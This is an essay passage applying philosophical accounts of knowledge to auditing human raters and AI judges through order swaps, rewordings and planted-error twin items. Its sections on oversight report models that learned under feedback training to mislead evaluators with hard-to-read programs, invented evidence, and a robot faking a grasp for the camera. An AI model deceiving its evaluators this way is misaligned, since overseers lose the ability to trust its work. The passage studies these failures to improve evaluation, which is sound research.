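Questions with clear answers allow a more direct test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, and a model passes a family only by answering all four variants correctly on repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

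The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the test required consistency, they passed 86% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability to answer correctly.

If passing a family takes 16 right answers, four on each of four prompts, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 61% of families. The best models did much better, so their errors must have clustered in some families. Their right answers look safe on most families, but on about one in seven, a right answer on a single try was partly luck. Kelly and colleagues chose starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures. The models were also answering questions rather than judging other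 models' answers, although an AI judge often has to work out an answer before it can check one.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a similar gap in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Agents that can solve a task often fail on some runs. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

Rewording a question can show that a correct answer was lucky. In an example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B correctly answered a multiple-choice problem that asked for the value of z + 6/z. Given seven rewordings with the same meaning, it chose the right option twice, a wrong option three times and no valid option twice. An accuracy audit using only the original wording would have counted the answer as correct.

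### Swapping the order for AI judges

Repeating a comparison is a poor test of an AI judge, because developers can set a model to produce the same output every time. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used such settings with four small judges, three Qwen3 models and one Llama model. Repeating 100 comparisons changed none of their verdicts, while swapping the order of the two responses changed between 19 and 47.

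On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, swapping the order of the two responses flipped 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when it stayed the same after the swap, and 47% to 51% of the time when it flipped. A judge that picks opposite responses in the two orders must be right in exactly one of them. That right verdict is lucky because it depends on which response came first.

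Many studies report only whether a judge favours one position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of comparisons won by the first response was from one half. Across 21 judges, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can score zero on this measure and still be unsafe if it favours the first response in half of its comparisons and the second in the other half. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to even, but separate tests of each question found that order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of them.

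Other judges strongly favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

Newer judges do much better on this test. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five judges released in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places. All eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, did change theirs. An audit that relies on order swaps will therefore find little wrong with current AI judges, even if they depend on other cues.

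### Changing the wording

Lukassen and colleagues also changed the responses themselves, for example by rewriting one in an angry or cheerful tone. Since a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

If an edit changes 20% of verdicts and asking again without the edit changes 4%, the excess is 16 percentage points. Without this subtraction, a judge that guesses would appear in safety tests to react to every cue.

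Tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both responses in this test reached the correct answer, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry explanation may be worse than a calm one, so some of the changed verdicts could be defensible.

An order swap can't reveal a fault in most reward models, because they score each response separately. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of their nine kinds of test change the order or refer to the responses by label. The remaining four alter a response by adding padding, an emotional tone, a fake citation or broken reasoning. A developer could run those four on a reward model and check whether the better response still gets the higher score.

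Some developers accept a judge's verdict only if it stays the same when the order of the responses is swapped. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts. Zero tolerance would discard correct verdicts from Rater A in the same way. A flipped verdict is good evidence that luck played a part, but discarding the label is not always the best response.

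### Steady but wrong

Stable verdicts are useful to a developer only if they are also correct. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, the stable verdicts were still wrong 31% to 40% of the time. Someone who measured only whether the judges repeated themselves would have counted those errors as successes.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) distinguishes repeatability from accuracy. Claude Code graded 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart. Agreement between the two sets of total marks was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and no paper's grade changed. These results show that the grading was repeatable, but measuring its accuracy requires comparing the marks with a trusted grader's.

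Raters can be consistently wrong because they have misunderstood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She may give the same label every time and it may reflect a real preference, but she is answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

Consistent errors are a problem for stability tests but not for the safety condition, which applies only to true beliefs. The safety score also handles them correctly, since a rater who is wrong in all five presentations scores zero. However, to calculate the score, the developer needs a trusted answer for every presentation. Repeat tests are cheap largely because they don't need trusted answers, but without those answers the developer can't tell a consistent error from knowledge.

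### Truths that could not have been false

Mathematics is a problem for the narrow version of safety. In a case from *Global Safety*, Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, produces random answers. It happens to show 156, and she believes it. Since 12 × 13 is necessarily 156, she could not believe this and be wrong. Her belief is safe by Sosa's definition, but she doesn't know the answer.

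The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Because of their evolutionary history, all the frogs in his area are green, so his belief is true and would be true in every close case. He too satisfies the narrow condition without knowing that the frog is green. Similarly, if nearly every solution in a batch is correct, a rater who marks everything "correct" without checking a single line would give mostly safe labels.

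Pritchard first replied by limiting his theory to truths that could have been false, which doesn't help with Fred's case. He later widened the condition to cover whatever the person would believe on the same basis. Paige's calculator could easily have shown 146, and Fred could easily have taken a red object for green, so both beliefs count as unsafe under the wider condition. The safety score already partly works this way, since it counts a wrong label as an error even when the truth of the item can't change.

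A wider condition must specify what stays the same across cases. In another example from *Global Safety*, Sofia points at the only real apple in a bowl of plastic fruit and believes that it is an apple. If we hold fixed that her belief is based on an apple-like object, and the only such object is real, her belief still counts as safe, even though she could easily have pointed at a plastic pear and been fooled. *Global Safety* therefore includes everything the person might have concluded by the same competent method within the same inquiry. For a rater, the inquiry could be the labelling task, so a label on one arithmetic solution is safe only if the rater would also judge the other solutions in the task correctly. This seems right for an auditor, who rarely cares about one item for its own sake.

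### Knowledge that looks unsafe

Other cases suggest that safety demands too much. In an example from the philosopher Juan Comesaña, Andy is giving a Halloween party, and Judy stands at a crossroads telling guests to take the left road. Andy wants to avoid a man called Michael. If Michael comes, Judy will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest, who nearly came dressed as Michael, asks Judy for directions and correctly believes that the party is down the left road.

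Most people would say that this guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. If they are right, safety isn't necessary for knowledge.

In a similar case, a woman would have put a tasteless poison in someone's water if she had lost the lottery. She won, so the person drinks pure water and believes that it is pure. Williamson replies that drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water are such different bases for belief that the second case isn't close to the first. A defender of safety could say the same about Judy's directions with and without the plan to move the party. *Global Safety* objects that this reply proves too much, because seeing a real barn and seeing a painted façade would then also be different bases, and Henry's belief in the county of barn façades would be safe.

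Raters can be in the same position as the party guest. Suppose a rater checks a drug dosage in an accurate reference book, and the publisher nearly sent her a misprinted edition. Her label could easily have been wrong, but she did her job well and there is no reason to discount the label. Repeating, reordering and rewording the question wouldn't detect this risk, because she would consult the same accurate book each time. A low score on those tests is still a useful warning, since it shows that she herself is inconsistent.

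### Whether safety is worth wanting

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that philosophers have confused *safely believing a truth* with being *safe from error*. A person safely believes a truth if that particular belief would stay true in close cases, and is safe from error if they would get the right answer whatever it was. Piller thinks that only being safe from error matters to someone who wants to find out the truth.

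He points out that people seeking the truth try to fit their beliefs to the world, not the other way round. Someone who believes that a colleague owns a Ford could make the belief true by buying one for a colleague, but this would be cheating. Similarly, a developer could make every "yes" label safer by filling the batch with items whose right answer is "yes". The labels would be true in more of the close cases, but the rater would be no better at judging.

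The objection is strong against Sosa's version, which covers only cases where the person holds the same belief, but weaker against the broader versions, which also count other answers the person might have given. A defender of the safety condition can accept Piller's distinction and say that these broader versions are already meant to capture safety from error. But that defence works only if the close cases include some in which the right answer is different. Piller concludes that being safe from error amounts to being sensitive to the relevant distinctions.

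Deciding which cases count as close remains partly a matter of judgment. Safety scores will be high if a developer tries only trivial rewordings, and lower if the developer searches for the hardest variants, as Kelly and colleagues did for their starting prompts. Williamson's view that closeness depends partly on prior judgments about knowledge helps little here, because an auditor who already knew which labels were warranted wouldn't need the test.

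A practical reply is to choose the cases before testing, based on what the rater or AI judge will encounter in use. If the software shuffles responses, a swapped order is a very close case. If users phrase questions about boiling points in many ways, those phrasings are close cases too, but questions about nuclear physics are not. The score then measures safety across the chosen cases. Two developers may reasonably choose different cases, so their scores are comparable only if both publish the ones they used.

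## Whether the label would change if the truth changed (the sensitivity condition)

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at 9:12 and correctly reads the time as 9:12 fails this test, because they would have believed the same thing if they had looked a minute later. A rater who marks every solution "correct" also fails, even if every solution in the batch is correct.

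### Nozick's two conditions

Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, credit earlier versions of the idea to Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. Nozick paired two conditions on a person's belief in a proposition p:

- If p were false, the person would not believe p.
- If p were true, the person would believe p.

Philosophers now call the first condition *sensitivity* and the second *adherence*. A belief that meets both *tracks* the truth.

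Suppose a rater approves a program that sorts a list of names. Her approval is sensitive if she would have rejected the program had it contained a bug. Her approval is adherent if she would still have approved a slightly different but equally correct version, such as one with other variable names.

Most philosophers have lost interest in adherence. Steven Luper, for example, argues that people can know things by methods that sometimes miss a truth. A developer still has a practical reason to keep adherence, because a rater who rejects everything never approves a faulty program and so would pass a test of sensitivity alone.

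### Why sensitivity and safety differ

Safety and sensitivity concern different cases, although they sound equivalent. Safety ("if she believed it, it would be true") covers only cases close to the actual one. Sensitivity ("if it were false, she would not believe it") depends on the closest case in which the belief is false, which may be far away.

A belief can therefore be safe but insensitive. Zhao (2025) retells an example from Ernest Sosa in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed. He believes the bag is now in the basement, and it is. The bag could not easily have got stuck, so his belief is safe. But it is insensitive, because he would still believe the bag was in the basement if it had got stuck.

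A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. Suppose the most likely fault in a program is a typing error that makes it crash, which the rater would notice. A loop that stops one step early is almost as likely, and she would miss it. Her approval passes Nozick's test, since she would have rejected the program in the closest case where it was faulty, but she could still easily have been wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether sensitivity or safety matters more. Topey objects in *Saving Sensitivity* that a belief can be safe without responding to the facts at all, as with colour-blind Fred's belief about the green frog. John Greco prefers safety because he thinks people use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, and what an informant would believe in remote circumstances doesn't matter for that purpose.

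Greco's argument is weaker for raters than for ordinary informants, because developers keep changing the model whose responses the raters judge. A kind of error that is rare in one batch may be common in the next.

### From the two conditions to error rates

An auditor can measure how often a rater rejects faulty programs, but can't observe what the rater would have done if a particular program had been faulty. The share of faulty programs the rater rejects, the true negative rate, resembles Nozick's sensitivity, and the share of sound programs the rater approves, the true positive rate, resembles adherence.

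In a constructed example, a rater approves 95% of sound programs and 60% of faulty ones:

| What the rater does | Nozick's term | Statisticians' term | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves sound programs | Adherence | True positive rate, or "sensitivity" | 95% |
| Rejects faulty programs | Sensitivity | True negative rate, or "specificity" | 40% |

The two vocabularies conflict here, since a statistician would say that this rater's sensitivity is 95%. They agree in studies that count finding a fault as the positive result, because the true positive rate is then the share of faults the judge catches.

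Suppose a rater judges 1,000 programs, 900 of them sound. She approves 855 of the sound programs and rejects 40 of the faulty ones, so her accuracy is 89.5%. Someone who approved everything without looking would score 90%. Of her 915 approvals, 93% are right, so a developer who checked only those would find little wrong. Yet she rejects only 40 of the 100 faulty programs, so her sensitivity in Nozick's sense is 40%.

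Accuracy hides this because it weights the two rates by how common each kind of program is:

accuracy = s × adherence + (1 − s) × sensitivity

Here s is the share of programs that are sound. When s is 90%, adherence counts nine times as much as sensitivity. If half the programs were sound, the same rater's accuracy would be 67.5%, and 39% of her approvals would be wrong.

The true negative rate is still an imperfect stand-in for Nozick's condition, because faulty programs tend to differ from sound ones in other ways. They may be shorter or untidier, for example. A rater who rejected untidy programs could have a high true negative rate without noticing any bugs.

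### Measuring sensitivity with twin items

*Twin items* remove most of these other differences. The auditor copies a program known to be sound, plants one bug in the copy, and runs tests to confirm that the copy fails. The rater judges the two versions far enough apart that she can't compare them.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) scores such pairs by a measure called paired discrimination:

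Δ = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty twin − pairs where the judge flags only the sound twin) / all pairs

This score equals the share of faulty twins that the judge flags minus the share of sound twins that the judge flags. A judge who flags everything, approves everything or tosses a coin scores zero. The rater in the example flags 40% of faulty programs and 5% of sound ones, so if those rates hold for twins, her score is 0.35.

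Pairing also lets us estimate how many right approvals are insensitive. Out of 100 pairs, this rater approves 95 sound twins and 60 faulty ones. She rejects the sound twin in only five pairs, so at least 55 of the faulty twins she approves belong to pairs in which she approves both. So for between 55 and 60 of her 95 right approvals, she would have approved the program with the bug as well.

Twins can reveal that a rater relies on a cue even if the auditor doesn't know what the cue is. Consider rater C, who always picks the longer response. The auditor changes a detail in the question so that the other response becomes correct, without changing the length of either response. C picks the same response both times and is right exactly once, so C's accuracy across the twins is 50%. A rater who followed a confident tone would also score 50%, provided the edit left the tone unchanged. Raters A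 and B, who were right 80% of the time in the earlier audit, would still be right about 80% of the time, so the auditor can't use twins to distinguish A's random slips from B's guesses.

### When the judge can't see the difference

Sometimes a judge cannot be sensitive to the truth because the evidence shown would look the same either way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which evaluators compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

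In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) treat this as a false belief about what the robot had done. The evaluators were right to value grasping, but they mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand grasping it. Lang and Forré suggest modelling what evaluators believe they have seen, so that training can reward the behaviour they meant to approve.

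Ghafouri measured how missing evidence affects AI judges, using records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug. Ghafouri planted 416 faults, including a dose ten times too high and a skipped laboratory check. The faults were of eight types, and each was planted in a separate copy of a correct record. Six openly available models then judged the records.

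When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, their score was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. The score had to be close to zero because the twins looked identical. But the judges also flagged 56% of the correct records, so they would have seemed fairly vigilant to someone who counted only the faults they flagged.

The average score across all faults rose to 0.75 when judges saw the agent's full record, including its actions, the hospital system's replies and the agent's written reasoning. Adding only the replies to the actions raised the score by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. A developer who wants more sensitive labels may therefore do better to show judges the underlying data than the model's explanation.

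### When the difference is there to see

Judges also miss errors they could have found. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark any errors, and they marked a sample themselves for comparison.

In assertive responses, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of cases and the researchers in 24.6%. In cautious responses, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. By the researchers' count, assertive responses had errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The two sets differed in more than assertiveness, because the cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, but the crowdworkers' reports still moved in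 the opposite direction from the researchers' count.

Training a model on feedback can make its errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's work before and after such training. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they approved wrong work, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training:

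| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In Nozick's terms, the evaluators' sensitivity on programs fell from about 70% to 52%. Training hardly made the model more accurate, and the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before, so laziness doesn't explain the drop. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators usually wrote. On questions, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

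The models in that experiment were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The result still shows that a rater's sensitivity can change with the model being rated. A score measured on one model's errors may overstate the rater's sensitivity to the next model's errors.

Recent AI judges also approve a good deal of faulty work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 proposed changes to a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The errors arose naturally in AI agents' work. Opus 5.5 approved 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting.

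The low-effort reviewer is much like the rater in the worked example. If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for this framework, the reviewer's accuracy would be 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for approving everything.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. An AI coder reviewed the 55 wrong changes and judged that, for 32 of them, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes a review tool, but their conclusion that no setting was a strong safeguard is unfavorable to such tools.

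Other tests had similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) found that roughly 60% to 65% of errors by its three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid formal proofs from flawed ones. When the flawed proof was a minimal variation of the valid one, Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 46% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 26%, though both models have since been superseded.

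*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Models acting as court judges received the correct record and submissions in which the researchers had planted an error. They adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. But the models may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record. If so, their rulings might not have changed if the record had been different.

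Recent studies that plant errors to see whether people catch them are harder to find. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) tested 917 students by inserting small bugs into AI-written code they were given. Students succeeded in 89.6% of all sessions, but that figure isn't the share of planted bugs they caught.

A judge may also notice a fault and approve the work anyway. Ghafouri examined 40 records that judges had called safe and found nine explanations in which the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the hospital record. For those nine, better instructions about what counts as an error might help more than better evidence.

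### How twins can mislead

A planted error can leave a visible trace, such as an odd comment or a change in writing style. A judge who doesn't understand the error could then use that trace to flag the faulty version, and would pass the test by luck.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate errors carry a trace that makes them easier to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared errors that models made naturally with errors they made when instructed to be subtly inaccurate. The natural errors were the hardest for reward models to detect. A trace in the deliberate errors may explain the difference, but those errors could simply have been cruder. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was little better than guessing on flaws that arose from ordinary training on feedback.

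Researchers limit the problem in several ways. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) inserts an error into one response and matching harmless text at the same place in the other, so that both have been edited. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changes numbers by fixed rules, such as swapping two digits, which avoids the stylistic traces a model would leave if it rewrote the text. Ghafouri added copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and found that the judges' verdicts hardly changed.

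Harmless edits also make it possible to correct the score for a judge's reaction to editing itself. Suppose a judge flags 5% of the original programs, 25% of harmlessly edited copies and 40% of faulty twins. The simple score is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, but 20 of those 35 percentage points come from reacting to an edit of any kind, and only 15 reflect the bug.

The sound version in each pair must actually be free of flaws. *Pramana* (2026) planted bugs in programs from two standard collections and found that AI reviewers flagged supposedly clean programs at a rate about 40 percentage points higher in one collection than in the other. Inspection showed that some of those programs had real defects that the tests had missed.

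The choice of bugs can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point, on every run. The next set of bugs broke a field's conventions, for example by always dividing an insurance premium by 365 days, and detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. These figures are rough because each experiment used only five programs, but *FormalRewardBench* shows a similar spread. One judge, CompassJudger-14B, was right in every pair where the flawed proof contained inserted Python code, but in only 2% of pairs where the flawed proof was wordy.

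A sensitivity score therefore means little without a description of the planted errors. Researchers can make these errors more realistic by starting with one that a model made and correcting it to create the sound version of the pair.

### Which objections matter to an audit

Philosophers have criticised Nozick's condition for decades, most famously because it conflicts with *closure*, the principle that if people know some things and see that another follows from them, they can come to know that too. On Nozick's account, I can know that I have hands, because if I had lost them I would have noticed. Having hands plainly rules out being a handless brain in a vat with all my present experiences. But on his account I can't know that I am not such a brain, because if I were, I would still think I wasn't.

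A rater can be in the same position. She may be sensitive to whether a program works, because her tests would catch any likely bug, but insensitive to whether it has a fault that those tests can't detect. This is a problem if sensitivity is part of the definition of knowledge, because she could then know that the program works without knowing that it lacks the fault, even though a working program has no such fault. It isn't a problem for an auditor, who can plant both kinds of fault and report a separate score for each.

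A related example from Saul Kripke is more relevant to audits. Suppose Henry is looking at a real red barn in the county of barn façades, where nobody can build a red façade. His belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because a façade would have been another colour, but his belief that he sees a barn is not. Topey holds that in cases like this a belief can be sensitive without responding to the facts in the right way. In an audit, a trace in a badly made twin plays the same part as the colour.

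Jonathan Vogel objects that people can know they aren't mistaken, even though they would still think so if they were mistaken. Wallbridge (2016), in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, replies that this objection ignores the basis of the belief, and that repairing the objection turns it into the closure objection. Whoever is right, an auditor learns little by asking a rater whether she mislabelled an item, because the rater will probably say no whether she did or not.

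Ernie's rubbish chute raises the problem of *inductive knowledge*, which rests on past experience. Most people would say that Ernie knows where the bag is, even though his belief is insensitive. The same is true of the rater who checks a drug dosage in an accurate reference book. If an auditor planted a misprint there, she would approve the wrong dosage, but this would not show that she judges badly. The objection therefore affects audits, and a sensible response is to plant errors that could realistically occur in the rater's work. Some philosophers reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible as an account of ordinary knowledge, but a developer could easily let raters record "very likely correct".

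Necessary truths are a bigger problem for the definition than for the audit. On the usual reading, Paige's belief that 12 × 13 is 156 passes Nozick's test automatically, just as it passed the narrow version of safety. Topey suggests also counting impossible cases that the person couldn't have ruled out in advance. An auditor doesn't need this change, because the rater's label is about the solution on the screen. That solution could have given 146, and the auditor can show her a twin that does.

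The objection with the most practical consequences concerns how to describe the judge's method. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well, and she would have believed them. Yet she surely knows he is well, so Nozick held the method fixed. If her grandson were ill and she judged by looking at him, she would not believe he was well.

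Zhao points out that others use a second version of the condition, which asks only whether she would believe he is well by the same method in the closest case where he is ill. If her eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one, her belief still counts as sensitive on this version, because she would rely on her family instead if he were ill. Nozick's version gives the right answer here, but it implies that Ernie doesn't know where the rubbish is. Zhao concludes that neither version handles every case.

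Twin tests follow Nozick's version, since the auditor gives the rater the faulty program and has her judge it in the usual way. She has to be free to read the program, run it, and notice what is different. Wallbridge notes that if the evidence had to be identical, no belief would ever be sensitive, because anyone would believe the same thing given the same evidence.

The grandmother's family also has a counterpart in labelling. Suppose automatic tests remove most faulty programs before a rater sees them. A faulty program would rarely be approved, even if the rater approved everything that reached her. The labelling process as a whole would be sensitive even though the rater was not. A developer who wants to know whether the rater is sensitive has to give her the faulty twins without filtering them through the automatic tests, while one who cares only about the final labels should run the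 tests on them first.

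## Whether the label is right because of the rater's skill (reliabilist accounts of competence)

Safety and sensitivity both concern what a rater would have done in other cases. *Reliabilists* ask how she arrived at the label she gave. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true rather than false beliefs. Ernest Sosa later required that the belief be true because of the person's competence, which is close to what warrant means for a label.

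### A track record and a tendency

Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to the truth. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away. The process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, as when a good rater makes an honest error. A person can also be justified without being able to defend the belief, as when someone learned a date from a good source but has forgotten the source.

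Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. Suppose a developer gives raters a reference sheet on which 10% of the entries are wrong. A rater who applies the sheet flawlessly will score about 90%, although she would score 100% with a correct sheet.

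The word "tends" can refer either to how often the process actually produces true beliefs in the long run or to its *propensity* to produce them, which also covers cases that could have arisen but didn't. Goldman left the choice open because people ordinarily assume that the two are about the same. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to algorithms and prefers the propensity reading.

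An accuracy audit measures only how often a rater was actually right in a sample. Rater C, who picks the longer response, was right 80% of the time in the audit but only 30% of the time on the next batch. To estimate C's propensity to be right, an auditor has to include kinds of items that are rare or missing in the current batch.

Goldman also imagined a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually comes true. If wishful thinking still doesn't justify beliefs in that world, one explanation is that reliability counts only in surroundings that nobody has manipulated. People who write gold questions can accidentally make a poor method reliable, much as in the lawyers' comparisons, where picking the longer piece of work was almost always right.

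### Which items to count

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief can be accurately described as vision, as judging trees by the shape of their leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the transparent window). Each of these kinds of process has its own success rate. Reliabilists have to say which rate decides whether Smith's belief is justified, and Conee and Feldman call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

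An auditor faces the same problem when choosing the items over which to calculate a rater's accuracy. In a constructed example, a rater answers 1,000 gold questions, of which 750 concern prose and 250 concern code:

| Description of the task | Right labels | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | About 85% accuracy on batches that are three-quarters prose |
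| Comparing prose | 712 of 750 (95%) | About 95% accuracy on similar prose |
| Comparing code | 138 of 250 (55%) | Accuracy on code that may be no better than guessing |
| Judging one particular code item | 1 of 1 (100%) | Nothing about any other item |

If the pass mark were 80%, her overall accuracy would qualify her to judge code. But the 95% interval for her accuracy on code runs from 49% to 61%, so she may know nothing about it.

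The choice of class also changes how many of her right labels appear lucky. If she guesses at random whenever she doesn't know the answer, about half her guesses will be right. Since she made 150 errors, about 150 of her 850 right labels, or 18%, were probably lucky. The same calculation gives a lucky share of about 5% for prose alone and 81% for code alone.

The developer could divide code further, for example into five programming languages and five kinds of task, making 25 classes with ten items each. Six right answers out of ten give an interval of 31% to 83%, which is almost useless. Even if her true accuracy were 55% in every class, she would have a 44% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten in at least one of them. To measure each class to within about five percentage points, the developer would need roughly 380 items per class, or 9,500 in all.

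Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, gives Feldman's names for the problems with classes that are too broad or too narrow. A class that is too broad has the *no-distinction problem* because it treats good and bad judgments alike. A class with only one member has the *single-case problem* because its reliability is 100% if the belief is true and zero if it is false.

Statisticians can reduce the problem with small classes by moving each figure towards the average for the wider class. If they count her 55% average on code as 20 extra items with 11 correct, a score of nine out of ten becomes (9 + 11)/30, or 67%. The right weight depends on how much the classes really differ, which statisticians also have to estimate.

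### Ways to choose a class

One reply to the generality problem relies on everyday categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an experiment by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that they largely agreed on which verb described how each character had formed the belief. But agreement doesn't make a category useful. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance is enough to see a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves. Similarly, "judging code" covers both spotting a missing bracket and spotting a subtle timing fault.

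James Beebe's proposal is closer to a statistical rule. He takes the broadest class that nobody can divide further in a way that changes the success rate. The class of all items is too broad for the rater in the example, because dividing it gives success rates of 95% and 55%. If she is right on 95% of both letters and essays, there is no need to divide prose into those two groups.

Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this rule either fails to pick a single class or makes reliability the same as truth. The second result could come about because one can always divide items into those the rater got right and those she got wrong. An auditor can avoid this by listing the possible divisions before looking at any labels, then checking them on new items.

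Mark Heller argues that the right class depends on context. Critics doubt that context always picks out exactly one, but a developer doesn't need exactly one. With separate rates, the developer can calculate the accuracy to expect on any planned mixture:

expected accuracy = (share of prose × 95%) + (share of code × 55%)

For the rater in the example, this gives 75% on a batch that is half code and 59% on one that is 90% code.

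Other reliabilists reply that everyone has this problem. In an example from Goldman, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and Henry can tell that she is reliable though he can't describe her technique. That seems right for shots like the ones Henry has watched. He would be less justified in predicting how she shoots from twice the distance, just as an auditor would be less justified in predicting how a rater does on kinds of items the audit left out.

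Matthew Frise points out that reliability can also change over time, as weather forecasts have improved. Raters gain practice and companies update AI judges, so an audit result needs a date and, for an AI judge, a version number.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Even a very reliable rater can get a label right by luck. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), explains Sosa's terms for such cases. An archer's shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful archer's arrow off course and another blows it back to the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

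Two slips can cancel out in labelling too. Suppose a rater works out that "yes" is the better answer to a question about boiling water on a mountain. She misremembers which side of the screen "yes" is on, but accidentally presses the other button, so the software records "yes". Her judgment was skilful and her label is right, but she would have recorded "no" if she had pressed the button she meant to.

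Sosa divides competence into *skill*, *shape* and *situation*. A good driver has the skill even when asleep. To drive well, she must also be in good shape, which means awake and sober, and in a suitable situation, such as a sound road in good weather.

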